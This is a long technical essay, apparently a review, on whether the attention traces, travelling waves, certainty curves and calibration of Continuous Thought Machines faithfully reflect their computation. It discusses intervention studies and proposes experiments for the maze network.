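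This procedure can produce travelling waves from neurons that don't influence each other at all. Suppose every neuron follows a sine wave of the same frequency but with its own starting phase. Over full cycles, the average squared difference between two neurons' activity is

1 − cos(φ₁ − φ₂)

where φ₁ and φ₂ are their phases. Neurons with similar phases have similar activity, so a good layout arranges them in a ring in order of phase. When the activity plays back, each neuron peaks just after its neighbour, and a band of high activity circles the ring. No signal has passed from neighbour to neighbour. The layout has simply sorted the neurons by when they peak.

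In the cortex, by contrast, a wave crosses physical tissue, where neurons' positions don't depend on how similar their activity is. The CTM has no such tissue, and neurons that are neighbours on the map have no special connection. Darlow and colleagues acknowledge that the waves cross a learned map in an "all-to-all network", and don't assign the waves a function. Applying the same layout to an LSTM's neurons, or to independent oscillators with the CTM's range of frequencies, would show how much of the effect is specific to the CTM.

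### The successor's attention

Regan and colleagues claim that the Continuous Memory Machine preserves the CTM's "interpretable attention patterns". They support this with a picture of its attention following a path through part of a 39 by 39 maze while the network predicts the correct moves. A second picture shows attention shifting between regions of photographs from ImageNet-100. The main text contains no measure of how often either pattern occurs.

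The maze picture shows that path-following can reappear in a separately trained network with a different memory. But the new network keeps several features that could cause path-following: synchronisation, tokens without positional embeddings, a list of moves as output, and a curriculum that starts with the first moves. The team also trained a version with an LSTM in place of the CTM parts. A picture of its attention would be a useful comparison. However, that version got only about 46% of moves right, so its attention might not follow the path just because it hadn't learned the task.

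The photographs give even less reason to connect the movement of attention with success. A plain recurrent network was just as accurate as the Continuous Thought Machine (CTM) on ImageNet-100, but the main text doesn't show the plain network's attention. If it stayed in one place, the task doesn't require attention to move, and if it moved in the same way as the CTM's, the movement doesn't depend on the CTM's design.

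### How the teams chose the examples

A picture of one run says more about a network if nobody picked it for its appearance. The sources disclose very different amounts about this:

| Picture | What the source discloses about the choice |
|---|---|
| Maze with a route within 100 moves | Darlow and colleagues call it "a quintessential example" |
| Maze with a longer route | An example of emergent behaviour, with no method of selection |
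| 99 by 99 mazes | No method of selection |
| Two photographs in the technical report | A random draw from the validation set, with no number of images drawn |
| Four more photographs in its appendix | Index numbers in the validation set, and a remark that each shows something interesting or unique |
| Photographs in the announcement | Sakana AI credits the photographer, Alon Cassidy, but gives no method of selection |
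| Neuron traces on CIFAR-10 | A random choice of the highlighted image, with no method for choosing neurons |
| Map of travelling waves | 200 images for the layout, with no method for choosing the displayed image |
| Successor's maze | Regan and colleagues show a crop and don't identify the training run |

The photographs in the technical report are the best documented. Drawing them at random helps guard against selective choice, although one of the two images is such a clear example of an uncertain prediction that later becomes correct that the team may have drawn several and chosen among them. Two of the four photographs in the appendix are misclassified. In one of these, the network reaches the right answer but ends on a wrong one, which the team calls "over-thinking". The index numbers let anyone with the released checkpoint look up the same images and their neighbours in the set.

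For mazes, the interactive demonstration on the project page partly makes up for the lack of information about how examples were selected. Visitors can run the CTM and see whether its attention follows the route on mazes that the team didn't pick for a figure. However, the demonstration shows only one trained network, and a small number of trials can miss a fairly common failure. If the network's attention strayed from the route on 14% of mazes, a visitor who tried 20 mazes would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

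## Patterns measured over many inputs: parity, sorting and certainty

A statistic over a whole test set shows how common a pattern is and doesn't depend on the choice of example. But averages can hide differences between inputs. If attention moved from left to right on half the inputs and from right to left on the rest, its average position would stay in the middle.

A concentrated average is easier to interpret because no attention weight can exceed 1. If the average weight on one position is 0.9, the weight there must be at least 0.5 for at least 80% of the inputs. A clear moving band in an averaged plot therefore means that most inputs produced about the same movement at about the same ticks.

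### Parity in two directions

For parity, where the network outputs the sign of the running product at each of 64 positions, Darlow and colleagues plotted attention averaged over many sequences at several stages of training. Averaging works here because position 10 has the same role in every sequence, whereas an average over many mazes would mix different routes and obscure them all.

Parity also avoids two problems with the maze pictures. First, each value becomes a separate token with a position label, and no convolution mixes neighbouring values, so the network can get a value only by attending to it. Second, training did not use a curriculum that scored the first positions first.

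In the network with 100 ticks, attention moves from the beginning of the sequence to the end, and the network's certainty about the answer at each position rises as attention reaches it. The answer at position 40 depends on all of the first 40 values, so a backbone can't have supplied it in advance, as it might have for a maze. But the softmax function gives every position some weight at every tick, so the network also receives a faint signal from positions its attention has not yet reached.

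The network with 75 ticks reads the sequence backwards and gets most positions right at the same time, in the last few ticks. Darlow and colleagues suggest that this network is "carrying out a form of planning", because it builds up its understanding of the data before it decides. However, a very simple rule produces both patterns. Start with 1 as the answer everywhere, and whenever you read a −1, flip the answer at that position and at all later ones. For the sequence −1, 1, −1, 1, the correct answers are −1, −1, 1, 1:

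| Values read | Answers when reading forwards | Answers when reading backwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 | −1, −1, −1, −1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | −1, −1, −1, −1 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| 3 | −1, −1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| 4 | −1, −1, 1, 1 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |

Reading forwards settles the answers one position at a time. Reading backwards settles none of them until it reaches the first value, because every answer includes that value as a factor. All four answers are wrong just before that step and right just after it, and no method reading in that direction could settle any of them sooner. The late, simultaneous answer therefore follows from the reading order and is not evidence of planning. One might also expect a planner to adapt its order to the input, but a backward sweep that remains after averaging over many inputs must be much the same for most sequences.

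The direction doesn't depend on the number of ticks either, since the two successful 75-tick networks read in opposite directions. The third, which was unsuccessful, attended in another way. A statistic over inputs describes only one trained network, so researchers would also need statistics over many trained networks to describe the CTM as a design.

Darlow and colleagues also cite the order of learning as evidence of a sequential algorithm. Early in training, their networks got only the first positions right, and later positions became correct as training went on. But later answers depend on more values, so almost any method would learn the early ones first. The 75-tick configuration also learned in this order, even though one of its networks ended up reading the sequence backwards.

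The evidence for the eight attention heads comes from single inputs. On a typical sequence, some heads attended only to values of 1, some only to values of −1, and others to both. Some heads barely moved, and others moved quickly through the sequence. Picking out the −1s would be efficient, because a 1 never changes the running product.

The network performed poorly on a sequence made up entirely of 1s. The flipping rule would make this the easiest input, so the network had not learned that rule in a form that works on every sequence. An attention head that attends to −1s would have none to retrieve, but its weights must still sum to 1, so it would retrieve other values instead. This might explain the failure, though Darlow and colleagues did not investigate the cause. A random sequence of 64 values is all 1s about once in 18 billion billion draws, and training used about 12.8 million sequences.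 Average accuracy on a random test set of any practical size would almost certainly not have revealed the problem.

### Waiting times in sorting

The sorting network has no attention trace, but the timing of its outputs gives some information about how it works. At every tick it outputs either one of the thirty numbers it has to sort or a blank that means "nothing yet". The loss adds up the probabilities of all the timings that give the right order, so training rewards the correct order but no particular timing.

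On average, the network waited longest before its first output. The waits then fell to a minimum and rose slightly towards the end. They also tended to be longer when the next number was far from the previous one. Darlow and colleagues conclude that the network uses an internal algorithm that depends on how the numbers are laid out.

These two patterns overlap. In a sample of thirty numbers from a normal distribution, the two largest are on average about 0.43 apart and the middle two about 0.08, so larger gaps near the end could by themselves produce the late rise in waiting time. In a worked example, Darlow and colleagues compared each wait with the average for its place in the order. Waits that were longer than average for their place still tended to come at the larger gaps. This comparison removes the effect of place, but only for one set of numbers.

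The wait before each output grows with the gap between successive numbers, so the network does not release its outputs at a steady pace. This is also evidence against treating the wait as a measure of difficulty, since close numbers are harder to tell apart and should then take longer. The network could be performing a sweep, in which an internal level moves steadily through the range of values and the network outputs each number as the level reaches it. If the numbers are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 and the level rises by 0.1 per tick, the second number comes one tick after the first, and the third comes six ticks after that. Nobody has looked for such a level inside the network. The waits would also fit a network that works out the whole order early and then only times its outputs to match the gaps.

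Synchronisation may not cause the timing. In 2016, Alex Graves trained a recurrent network to sort 15 numbers, and it also paused before the first output and near the end.

### Partial results in digit arithmetic

In an example Darlow and colleagues give from the handwritten-digit task, the network has to compute 1 − 9, then subtract 1, add 8 and subtract 8, taking each result modulo 10 (so −8 becomes 2). The correct partial results are 2, 1, 9 and 1, and the network output these as the instructions arrived. It evidently began calculating before it had received the complete question.

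Training scored only the ticks after the signal to answer, so it did not directly reward partial results. But training problems had between one and four operations, and the input did not indicate in advance which would be the last. Updating the answer after each operation is a sensible way to handle this, and the readout makes those partial results visible. The task therefore explains much of why the calculation is readable.

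Darlow and colleagues note that the LSTM with one tick per input behaved similarly, so a network can produce readable partial results without synchronisation, private neuron networks or many ticks per input. Both kinds of network also handled more operations than they had seen in training, as expected if they calculate step by step. Darlow and colleagues don't report how many test problems produce correct partial outputs, although counting them would be easy and would show how typical the example is.

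### How quickly the photograph network becomes certain

On the validation set of photographs, the model's certainty passed 0.5 for every image early in the run, within about 4 ticks according to one passage of the technical report and within 20 according to another. It reached 0.8 for only about 80% of images. Most of these took fewer than 10 ticks, but some took much longer, up to 50.

These thresholds are less strict than they sound. Certainty depends on the logarithm of the number of classes, so with a thousand classes, a prediction spread evenly over four of them has a certainty of 0.8, and one spread evenly over 32 has a certainty of 0.5. An image that passes 0.8 at tick 8 may still have several plausible classes.

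Hannagan measured how soon the answer itself settles, using 512 images:

| Tick | Images whose predicted class still differs from the final one |
|---|---|
| 4 | 38% |
| 8 | 18% |
| 16 | 12% |
| 40 | 8% |

For most images, the network settles on a class long before its certainty peaks. It reaches its final choice by tick 4 for 62% of images, whereas the median tick of highest certainty, over a thousand images, was 39. The network predicts at every tick, and in those cases most of the looking around comes after it has settled on a class, although Darlow and colleagues describe it in the introduction to the NeurIPS version as "'looking around' images before predicting". Later ticks do change the answer for a minority of images, so the run isn't just a delay after a decision that the backbone has already made.

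Darlow and colleagues also compared ways of choosing a prediction. From about tick 15, taking the most certain prediction so far was more accurate than taking the current one, and an unweighted average of the scores was the least accurate. They infer that the network can produce wrong answers with low certainty before it reaches a better one, which agrees with Hannagan's figures.

The spread of threshold times shows that images differ in how quickly their predictions become concentrated, but not that the network does more work on harder images. Synchronisation values can grow even when activity stays the same. An image with a large lead for one class at the first tick would therefore cross the threshold earlier than one with a small lead, even if the network processed both in the same way.

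### Two clusters on CIFAR-100

Darlow and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 with different numbers of ticks and recorded when each was most certain. For every number of ticks, the peaks in certainty formed two clusters, one early and one late. The team suggests that the network might follow two different processes depending on the image, but says this needs more analysis.

Two clusters can also arise from a single process. If certainty moved at random, equally likely to rise or fall at every tick, the arcsine law implies that over a long run its peak would come in the first tenth about 20% of the time, in the last tenth another 20%, and in the middle tenth only 6%. Real certainty usually rises, so it isn't a random walk of this kind, but the example shows that an uneven distribution of peaks is weak evidence of a complicated process. Plotting the whole certainty curve for images from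 each cluster would be more informative, because two processes should produce recognisably different curves.

### Calibration and the comparison with people

A network is well calibrated if its probabilities match its success rate. For example, answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8 should be right about 80% of the time. Darlow and colleagues call the CTM's calibration perhaps their most striking result on photographs. On CIFAR-10, they report that the CTM is better calibrated than the LSTM, the feed-forward network and people.

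The calibration result depends on how Darlow and colleagues define the network's probability. They average the probability of the class that the network chose over the ticks, which generally lowers the figure because early predictions are less certain. If a class has a probability of 0.2 for the first 5 ticks and 0.98 for the other 45, the average is 0.90. Neural networks are often overconfident, so lowering their probabilities can improve calibration. The averaging is itself a kind of adjustment after training, although Darlow and colleagues contrast the CTM with networks that need one. The feed-forward network can't benefit from averaging because it makes only one prediction.

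Users are meant to take the answer from the most certain tick, so the calibration of the probability at that tick matters. That calibration could be noticeably worse, because choosing the most certain of 50 predictions favours overconfident ones.

The human baseline measures agreement between people. It comes from CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which many people labelled each image, and the "probability" of a label is based on the share of people who chose it. If 70% of people call a blurry animal a cat, and majorities of that size are right 95% of the time, the group looks underconfident even if every person was sure. Beating this baseline therefore doesn't mean that the CTM estimates its own reliability better than a person does. The report also describes the result inconsistently. According to a caption, the CTM fails in a way strikingly similar to humans, but according to the text, the LSTM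 is the model that shares their underconfidence.

The team also compared the networks' uncertainty with people's reaction times on the same images. Both the CTM and the LSTM tended to be less certain about images that people took longer to label, so this resemblance is not specific to synchronisation. In a separate comparison by difficulty, the CTM's accuracy followed people's most closely.

Calibration shows that a network's confidence carries information about whether its answer is right, but not how the network reached that answer. A network with no readable internal process can also be well calibrated.

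### Similarity between neurons

Darlow and colleagues also measured how varied the neurons' activity was in CIFAR-100 networks of different widths. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 if two series of values are proportional, −1 if they are proportional with opposite signs, and 0 if the products of their corresponding values sum to zero.

For each pair of images in a set of 128, the first measurement compared each neuron's activity on one image with its activity on the other, then averaged the results over all neurons. These averages were closer to zero in wider networks. Darlow and colleagues take this to mean that a wider network can encode more about an image.

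Averaging alone could produce this effect. If the similarities of individual neurons vary independently around zero, an average over 4,096 neurons will typically be four times closer to zero than an average over 256, even though the individual neurons are no more varied. Plotting the similarities neuron by neuron would remove the problem.

The second measurement compared different neurons on the same image and averaged over images. It avoids this artefact because the number of images doesn't change with width. The wider network's distribution was only slightly tighter in this measurement, which suggests that much of the effect in the first may come from its averaging.

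Without decay, the second measurement is a rescaled form of synchronisation:

cos(i, j) = Sᵢⱼ / √( Sᵢᵢ · Sⱼⱼ )

An average near zero is therefore ambiguous. A pair of neurons averages zero if its similarity is 0.6 on half the images and −0.6 on the rest, and that pair could help the readout tell the two groups apart. A pair with a similarity of 0 on every image also averages zero but gives the readout no information. The measurement rules out a network in which most neurons copy one another, but it doesn't show that the readout uses the differences between neurons.

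### The missing figure for mazes

The technical report does not state, in the main text or the appendices, how often attention follows the correct route over the 5,000 test mazes. The curves of accuracy by route length don't show this, because they measure the predicted moves rather than attention. Hannagan's study covers photographs and handwritten digits but not mazes, and the main text of the paper on the Continuous Memory Machine only illustrates path-following with a picture.

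A researcher would have to obtain this rate by comparing each attention trace with that maze's route and then averaging the agreement, rather than averaging the attention maps as for parity. The released maze checkpoint and maze sets would be enough for this. With 5,000 mazes, a rate of around 90% would have a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. The researcher should also report the rate separately for mazes the network solved and mazes it got wrong. If attention followed the correct route just as often on the mazes it got wrong, following the route would not be enough to solve a maze.

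## Interventions: testing whether the traces reflect the computation

Even if attention followed the correct route on every maze, the network might still get its answer in some other way. Researchers faced the same problem with text and image networks before the CTM existed, and most of the tests they developed also work on a CTM.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace tested the common assumption that the words with the largest attention weights are the reasons for a network's answer. They used recurrent networks that weigh the words of a text by attention and then classify the text or answer a question about it. They compared the attention weights with other measures of importance, such as how much the answer changed when they left a word out, and mostly found weak agreement. They then kept the trained network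 fixed and searched for very different attention weights that would give almost the same answer, which they often found. In one negative film review, attention could move from "waste" to uninformative words without changing the prediction.

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that finding a second set of weights doesn't show that the network didn't use the first. Jain and Wallace had also chosen their alternative weights separately for each text, whereas a real network has to compute its weights from the input. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole networks to give the original answers with different attention, and found this harder than choosing weights text by text. When they gave every word the same weight, accuracy hardly fell on some of the datasets, so the learned weights contributed little there.

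In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg distinguished plausible explanations from faithful ones and argued that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Two of their recommendations apply directly to the CTM. Researchers should not measure faithfulness by comparing an explanation with the one a person would give, because the network may have used another method. They should also test any claim that a design is inherently interpretable.

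An even simpler test comes from image recognition, where saliency maps highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to a network's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another. A map that depends on what the network has learned should then degrade. Some kinds of map did, but others still showed much the same outline of the object, similar to the output of an edge detector.

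The same problem has appeared in newer networks. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, examined language models that carry out some steps as lists of internal numbers, called latent thoughts, instead of written words. Earlier researchers had reported that one of these models, Coconut, seemed to search a graph by keeping several candidate paths open and gradually narrowing them down. Aswal and colleagues trained a control with the same curriculum but without the recurrence that was supposed to perform the search, and it showed the same pattern. When they kept the recurrence but disrupted the curriculum, the pattern reversed. The curriculum evidently shaped the observed pattern more than the recurrence did. The same could be true of the maze CTM, which also learned with a curriculum.

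Removing Coconut's latent thoughts barely changed its accuracy on the graph task, from 98.0% to 97.8%. The model therefore did not need the thoughts on the task where they appeared to show a search. On arithmetic, the same removal cut accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7%.

A removal test can miss a method that a network normally uses, because the network may fall back on another when that one is unavailable. Aswal and colleagues therefore also ran each model on an altered prompt and inserted activations from the original run. On the graph task, inserting the original latent thoughts did nothing to restore the original answer, so the thoughts had little influence even when they were present. On arithmetic, inserting all of Coconut's thoughts together restored the original answer better than inserting activations from anywhere else.

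### What the CTM's attention weights record

Some of the objections to attention as an explanation are weaker for the CTM, because an image can reach its neurons only through attention. When Hannagan cut off attention in the photograph network, the network gave every image the same answer, "football helmet". In a transformer, information about a word can also bypass attention through direct connections between layers. Each layer also mixes in information from other words, so by a late layer the numbers at a word's position may contain little about that word. The CTM's tokens don't change after the backbone computes them, so each token holds the same information at every tick.

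Each head's weights are therefore an exact record of how much of every token went into that head's average. Attention weights inside a transformer are not usually such an exact record of the original input. The record includes small weights, which a heat map can hide. If the strongest of 100 tokens has a weight of 0.3, the weights of the other 99 add up to 0.7, and the network may be using those tokens too.

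A large weight doesn't necessarily mean a large contribution. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.6 and values of size 1, and another has a weight of 0.3 and values of size 4. The second contributes twice as much to the average (1.2 against 0.6), although a heat map of the weights would show it as half as strong.

Different weights can also produce the same average. If three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3, full attention to the second gives 2, and so does equal attention to the first and third. The neurons receive only the average, so both cases affect them identically. In the photograph network, each head reduces 196 tokens to 64 numbers. The weights must sum to 1, so 195 of them can vary freely, and keeping the 64 numbers fixed still leaves at least 131 independent ways to shift the weights slightly. Alternative weights of the kind Jain and Wallace looked for therefore exist for every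 photograph, though they may be close to the originals.

The attention weights also record only how much each token contributes to the average passed to the synapse model. The synapse model can ignore most of that input, and the weights wouldn't show it. Because each token already mixes information from its surroundings, attention to a location doesn't establish which pixels mattered either. Finding out what the network did with the information available to it requires an experiment.

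### Changing the attention of the photograph network

Hannagan's paper appears to be the only published study that changes a CTM's attention or synchronisation during a run. He ran the released photograph checkpoint on 1,000 images, without retraining it, and altered the attention in several ways:

| Attention | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 72.3% |
| Queries from a different image at every tick | 67.5% |
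| The first tick's query throughout | 48.0% |
| Equal weight on every token | 14.5% |
| None | 0.1% |

Equal attention weights removed most of the network's accuracy, so where it attends clearly matters. But the drop overstates how much information equal weights destroy. A standard ResNet also averages its features over the whole image before classifying them, and still classifies well. The CTM never received such an average during training, so part of the drop probably comes from unfamiliar input. A CTM trained with equal weights from the start might do much better.

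Keeping the first query throughout lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points, so the network also benefits from changing its queries over the run. However, replacing its queries with those from another image lowered accuracy by only about 5 points. The movement of attention over a photograph is therefore mostly a routine that the network applies to every image. The places it attends to still differ between images because the same query matches different keys.

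Hannagan also replaced each image's query with the average query over all images at that tick. The resulting attention maps had a cosine similarity of 0.936 to the originals, where 1 would mean identical proportions. This figure overstates how close the maps are, because attention weights are all positive and two maps from successive ticks already have a similarity of 0.948. But it is well above the roughly 0.70 that a completely flat map could reach, given Hannagan's finding that attention is spread over the equivalent of about 96 of the 196 tokens.

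Sakana AI presented attention moving from a gorilla's eyes to its nose and mouth as a way to see the network's reasoning. The experiments suggest that this movement came from a largely fixed sequence of queries applied to the photograph's features, rather than from the network finding the eyes and then deciding to look at the nose, as a viewer would naturally assume. The trace affects the answer, but it reveals little about decisions made in response to what the network has found.

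Most of the neurons' activity doesn't depend on the changing queries either. Hannagan held the image tokens, the synchronisation values and the table of past signals fixed, and updated the neurons repeatedly. In 99.4% of cases they settled into a resting pattern, where their values stopped changing. In a normal run those quantities change at every tick, so the resting pattern keeps moving, and the neurons follow it one tick behind. When Hannagan froze the query, 97% of this movement remained. The travelling waves on the map of neurons come from the same movement, and Hannagan found no more of a link between them and the movement of attention than chance would produce.

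In two small CTMs with 128 neurons each, the trace had no real function: freezing or swapping the queries changed accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Attention was nearly uniform on the digits and only moderately selective on CIFAR-10. One could still plot a trace for these networks, so the CTM's architecture alone doesn't ensure that a trace has a function.

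Hannagan tested synchronisation too, on 512 images. He froze the neurons' values after tick 4 but let the network keep adding their products to its totals. By the last tick, certainty had risen to 0.98, above the 0.95 of a normal run, while accuracy had fallen from 73% to 28%. Repeating the same activity therefore makes the trained network more certain without making it more accurate, as the formula suggested it could. When Hannagan rescaled the class scores to the same overall size at every tick, average certainty stayed between 0.88 and 0.97 from the first tick. Most of the normal rise in certainty thus comes from growing scores, so plots of rising certainty are a poor guide to how the network's reasoning is progressing.

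Shuffling the ticks before adding them up left the final accuracy at 72%, as the formula implies for a network with almost no decay.

The study covers one checkpoint, and Hannagan notes that other tasks might produce different behaviour. In the technical report, Darlow and colleagues give accuracy and show attention for mazes, but they do not alter the attention to see what happens. Regan and colleagues do the same for the successor. Reviewers may have asked about this missing test, but the NeurIPS page for the paper by Darlow and colleagues has only the abstract, not the reviews or replies.

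A maze network could use a fixed routine even though every maze has a different route. If the backbone marks the route in the tokens, it could also mark each token's distance from the start. The same series of queries, for distance 1, distance 2 and so on, would then trace the correct route in every maze.

### Interventions on other networks that plan

Research on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets, provides an example of stronger evidence. A player can easily get a box stuck for good, so planning ahead helps. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a recurrent network that performs several internal steps before each move but has no built-in planning procedure.

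They began with probes, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal values. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether and from which direction the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it. The probes did much better on the network's internal values than on the raw picture of the board, so the network had computed something like a plan.

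The team then tested whether the network used this plan. They built levels with a short and a long route to the same goal, and added the patterns the probes had learned to the network's internal values to mark the longer route as the intended one. The agent then usually took the longer route, and random patterns were far less effective. This is better evidence than a drop in accuracy would have been, because almost any large disturbance makes a network fail, but few would make it follow a different plan that the researchers had chosen in advance.

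A recurrent network can find most of a maze route in one go, even when it has many steps available, so we should not assume that it searches step by step. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examines another recurrent maze solver, which repeatedly updates two sets of internal values. The researchers set one or the other to zero during runs on 1,000 puzzles and also tracked how the values changed. The unaltered network produced a valid route for about 92% of mazes. It made one large correction followed by small adjustments on mazes, but improved its answer gradually on Sudoku.

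Shen, Su and Kyrillidis (2026), in *One Model, Two Roles*, studied a similar network with two internal states. When they converted the states into pictures of the maze, one always showed a complete proposed route, while the other left some squares undecided. This looks like a division of labour between proposing and revising. The team then trained a version in which both states received the input image, and the undecided squares disappeared. Average accuracy on mazes was 71.0% with the visible division and 69.4% without it, a difference much smaller than the variation between seeds. The readable pattern contributed little that the maze scores could detect. (On Sudoku, the same change cost about eight percentage points.)

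Shen and colleagues also froze one state while the other continued. The two states depended on each other, but the effects varied between tasks and seeds. They call this a stress test because freezing puts a network in conditions that did not occur in training. The same caution applies to experiments on the CTM, so each needs a control that disturbs the network about as much as the intervention does without touching the part under test.

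### Scoring how well attention follows the route

Before intervening, a researcher needs a measure of how closely attention follows a route. The simplest is the share of ticks at which the most-attended token lies on the route. If the route crosses 25 of the 100 tokens, a randomly placed peak would land on it 25% of the time, so a score of 40% would be only 15 percentage points above chance.

Attention could get a perfect score by staying on the starting point for the whole run, because every peak would then be on the route. The order of the visits therefore has to count as well. One can measure it with Kendall's rank correlation, by numbering the route's tokens from 1 to 25 and comparing every pair of visits. If attention reaches tokens 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5 in that sequence, nine of the ten pairs are in the right order and one is reversed, so the score is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. The score is 1 for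 a perfect forward pass, −1 for a perfect backward pass and around 0 for a random order.

The table shows how the measures separate different traces over 75 ticks:

| Trace | Peaks on the route | Order | Route tokens visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadily from start to end | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| All the same tokens in random order | 100% | about 0 | 100% |
| Only the starting token | 100% | undefined | 4% |
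| Random tokens anywhere in the maze | 25% | about 0 | about 53% |

Chance is harder to estimate for real traces. If all 75 peaks were independent, the share on the route would typically differ from 25% by about 5 percentage points. But attention moves slowly, so the peaks are not all independent, and the share for a trace that visits only 15 independent places would typically differ by 11 points. Attention may also favour the centre of the maze, or corridors over solid wall. Scoring each trace against the routes of many other mazes would account for most of these effects. If the average score against those wrong routes is 35%, the score against the correct route should be compared with 35% instead of 25%.

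The comparison would be stricter if it included a decoy, a corridor in the same maze that leaves the start, runs for a similar distance and ends in a dead end. A network that merely drifts along corridors would score about as well on the decoy as on the route.

Researchers should score each head separately, because averaging the heads can produce movement that no single head makes. But with sixteen heads, one may follow the route well by chance, so researchers should choose the best head on one set of mazes and report its score on a different set.

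These scores compare attention with the correct route, and Jacovi and Goldberg warned against using that kind of comparison to test faithfulness. The scores show whether path-following is common enough to need an explanation. The experiments below test whether the network depends on it.

### Tests for the maze network

Most of these tests need only the released maze checkpoint, the maze sets and some code changes. With 1,000 mazes, the standard error of the share solved would be at most 1.6 percentage points.

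**Swapping synchronisation values.** Hannagan's swap of queries would be especially informative. The experimenter runs the network on two mazes side by side and, at every tick, replaces the 528 synchronisation values that control attention in the first run with those from the second. The first run then uses the second run's queries but keeps its own tokens. If the network searches step by step, attention should leave the first maze's route and most of the answer should be wrong. If attention still follows that route, the backbone must have marked it in the tokens. If attention leaves the route but the answer stays right, that would count heavily against the trace as an account of how the network solves the maze.

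Swapping the values that feed the answer would be far less useful. At the last tick, it would produce the other maze's answer, because the network computes its answer only from these values. Swapping the running totals halfway through would mix contributions from both mazes, but the totals don't affect the neurons, so one can work out the result without rerunning the network.

One can block a token by setting its attention score to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives it a weight of 0 and shares its weight among the others. For example, blocking the first of three tokens with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 changes the weights to 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Comparing the damage from blocking all 25 route tokens with that from blocking 25 others can be misleading. If the route holds 80% of the attention, 25 other tokens hold only about 7%, so blocking the route is a much greater disturbance.

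A fairer test compares blocking a short stretch of the route, say tokens 12 to 14, before attention reaches it with blocking the same stretch after attention has passed. Under the step-by-step account, the early block should leave the first moves right and spoil the moves from the gap onwards, while the late block should do little harm. If the later moves survive the early block, the network has information about them from elsewhere. Neighbouring tokens may supply some of it, so one should widen the gap until it covers more than the nearest neighbours. Equal damage from both blocks would suggest that missing tokens disrupt the network in general, regardless of timing.

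At tick 30, one could force attention onto the first token of a wrong turning, and in a control run onto an unconnected corridor. If attention steers the search, the network should sometimes continue into the wrong turning, and its predicted route should bend the same way for a few ticks. If the predicted route never changed in response, that would count against this account, but only weakly, because the newest product at tick 30 enters the synchronisation sum with a weight of only 0.18. A negative result would be stronger evidence if attention were redirected for five or ten ticks.

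**Changing the maze during a run.** The CTM reads the same tokens at every tick, so a researcher can replace them partway through with tokens from a nearly identical maze. In the new maze, a wall closes the correct branch at one fork and a new opening creates another route. If the network works out the route as its attention advances, it should find the new route when the change comes before attention reaches the fork, and mostly keep the old answer when the change comes well after. If timing makes no difference, the answer doesn't depend on when attention reaches the fork. Like the Sokoban experiment, this test predicts a specific different answer rather than a failure.

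A probe that predicts whether each token lies on the route can show how much of the route the backbone has computed before the first tick. If a quarter of the tokens lie on the route, always predicting "no" is right 75% of the time, so a useful probe has to beat that. It should also beat the same probe on an untrained backbone, which can already detect nearby walls. A score near 100% would mean that the backbone finds the route and the CTM mostly reads it from the tokens.

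A probe could also test whether the neurons' values encode the network's current position along the route. Attention tends to be further along at later ticks, so a probe that detects only the time would appear to detect the position. Hannagan found that much of the photograph network's activity follows the same course for every image, and a probe could probably read the tick from that activity. A fair test would therefore compare different mazes at the same tick. Even then, the synchronisation values that control attention must contain information about where it points, because the query comes from them, so finding position in those values would not show that the network uses it to choose its moves. To test that, a researcher would have to change the encoded position, as Bush and colleagues changed the plan, and see whether the next moves change too.

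One test, following Adebayo and colleagues, is to keep the trained backbone and give the rest of the network random weights. Attention should stop following the route. If it still tends to follow corridors, the tokens produce that part of the pattern. This test takes minutes, so it should be run before the more elaborate ones.

Comparing seeds requires more training runs, because the released maze checkpoint is a single trained network. In the 2026 experiments by Regan and colleagues, one of the three CTMs solved far more mazes than the other two. If attention follows the correct route equally well in all three, something else explains the difference in their success. The location of the first mistake would be more informative than an overall score, because even the weakest run got most of its moves right. If the first wrong move is number 40, we can check whether attention took the same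 wrong turning, and whether it did so before the prediction changed. If attention stays on the correct route while the network predicts a wrong one, the attention trace can't faithfully show how the network chose its moves.

Researchers can repeat these tests on an LSTM with the same backbone, disturbing its attention as well as plotting it. The comparison should cover only the part of each route that both networks solve. If redirecting the LSTM's attention there has no effect on its answer, the CTM's design has made the trace more informative. If the answer changes as the step-by-step account predicts, an observer can read the LSTM's search just as well, without synchronisation.
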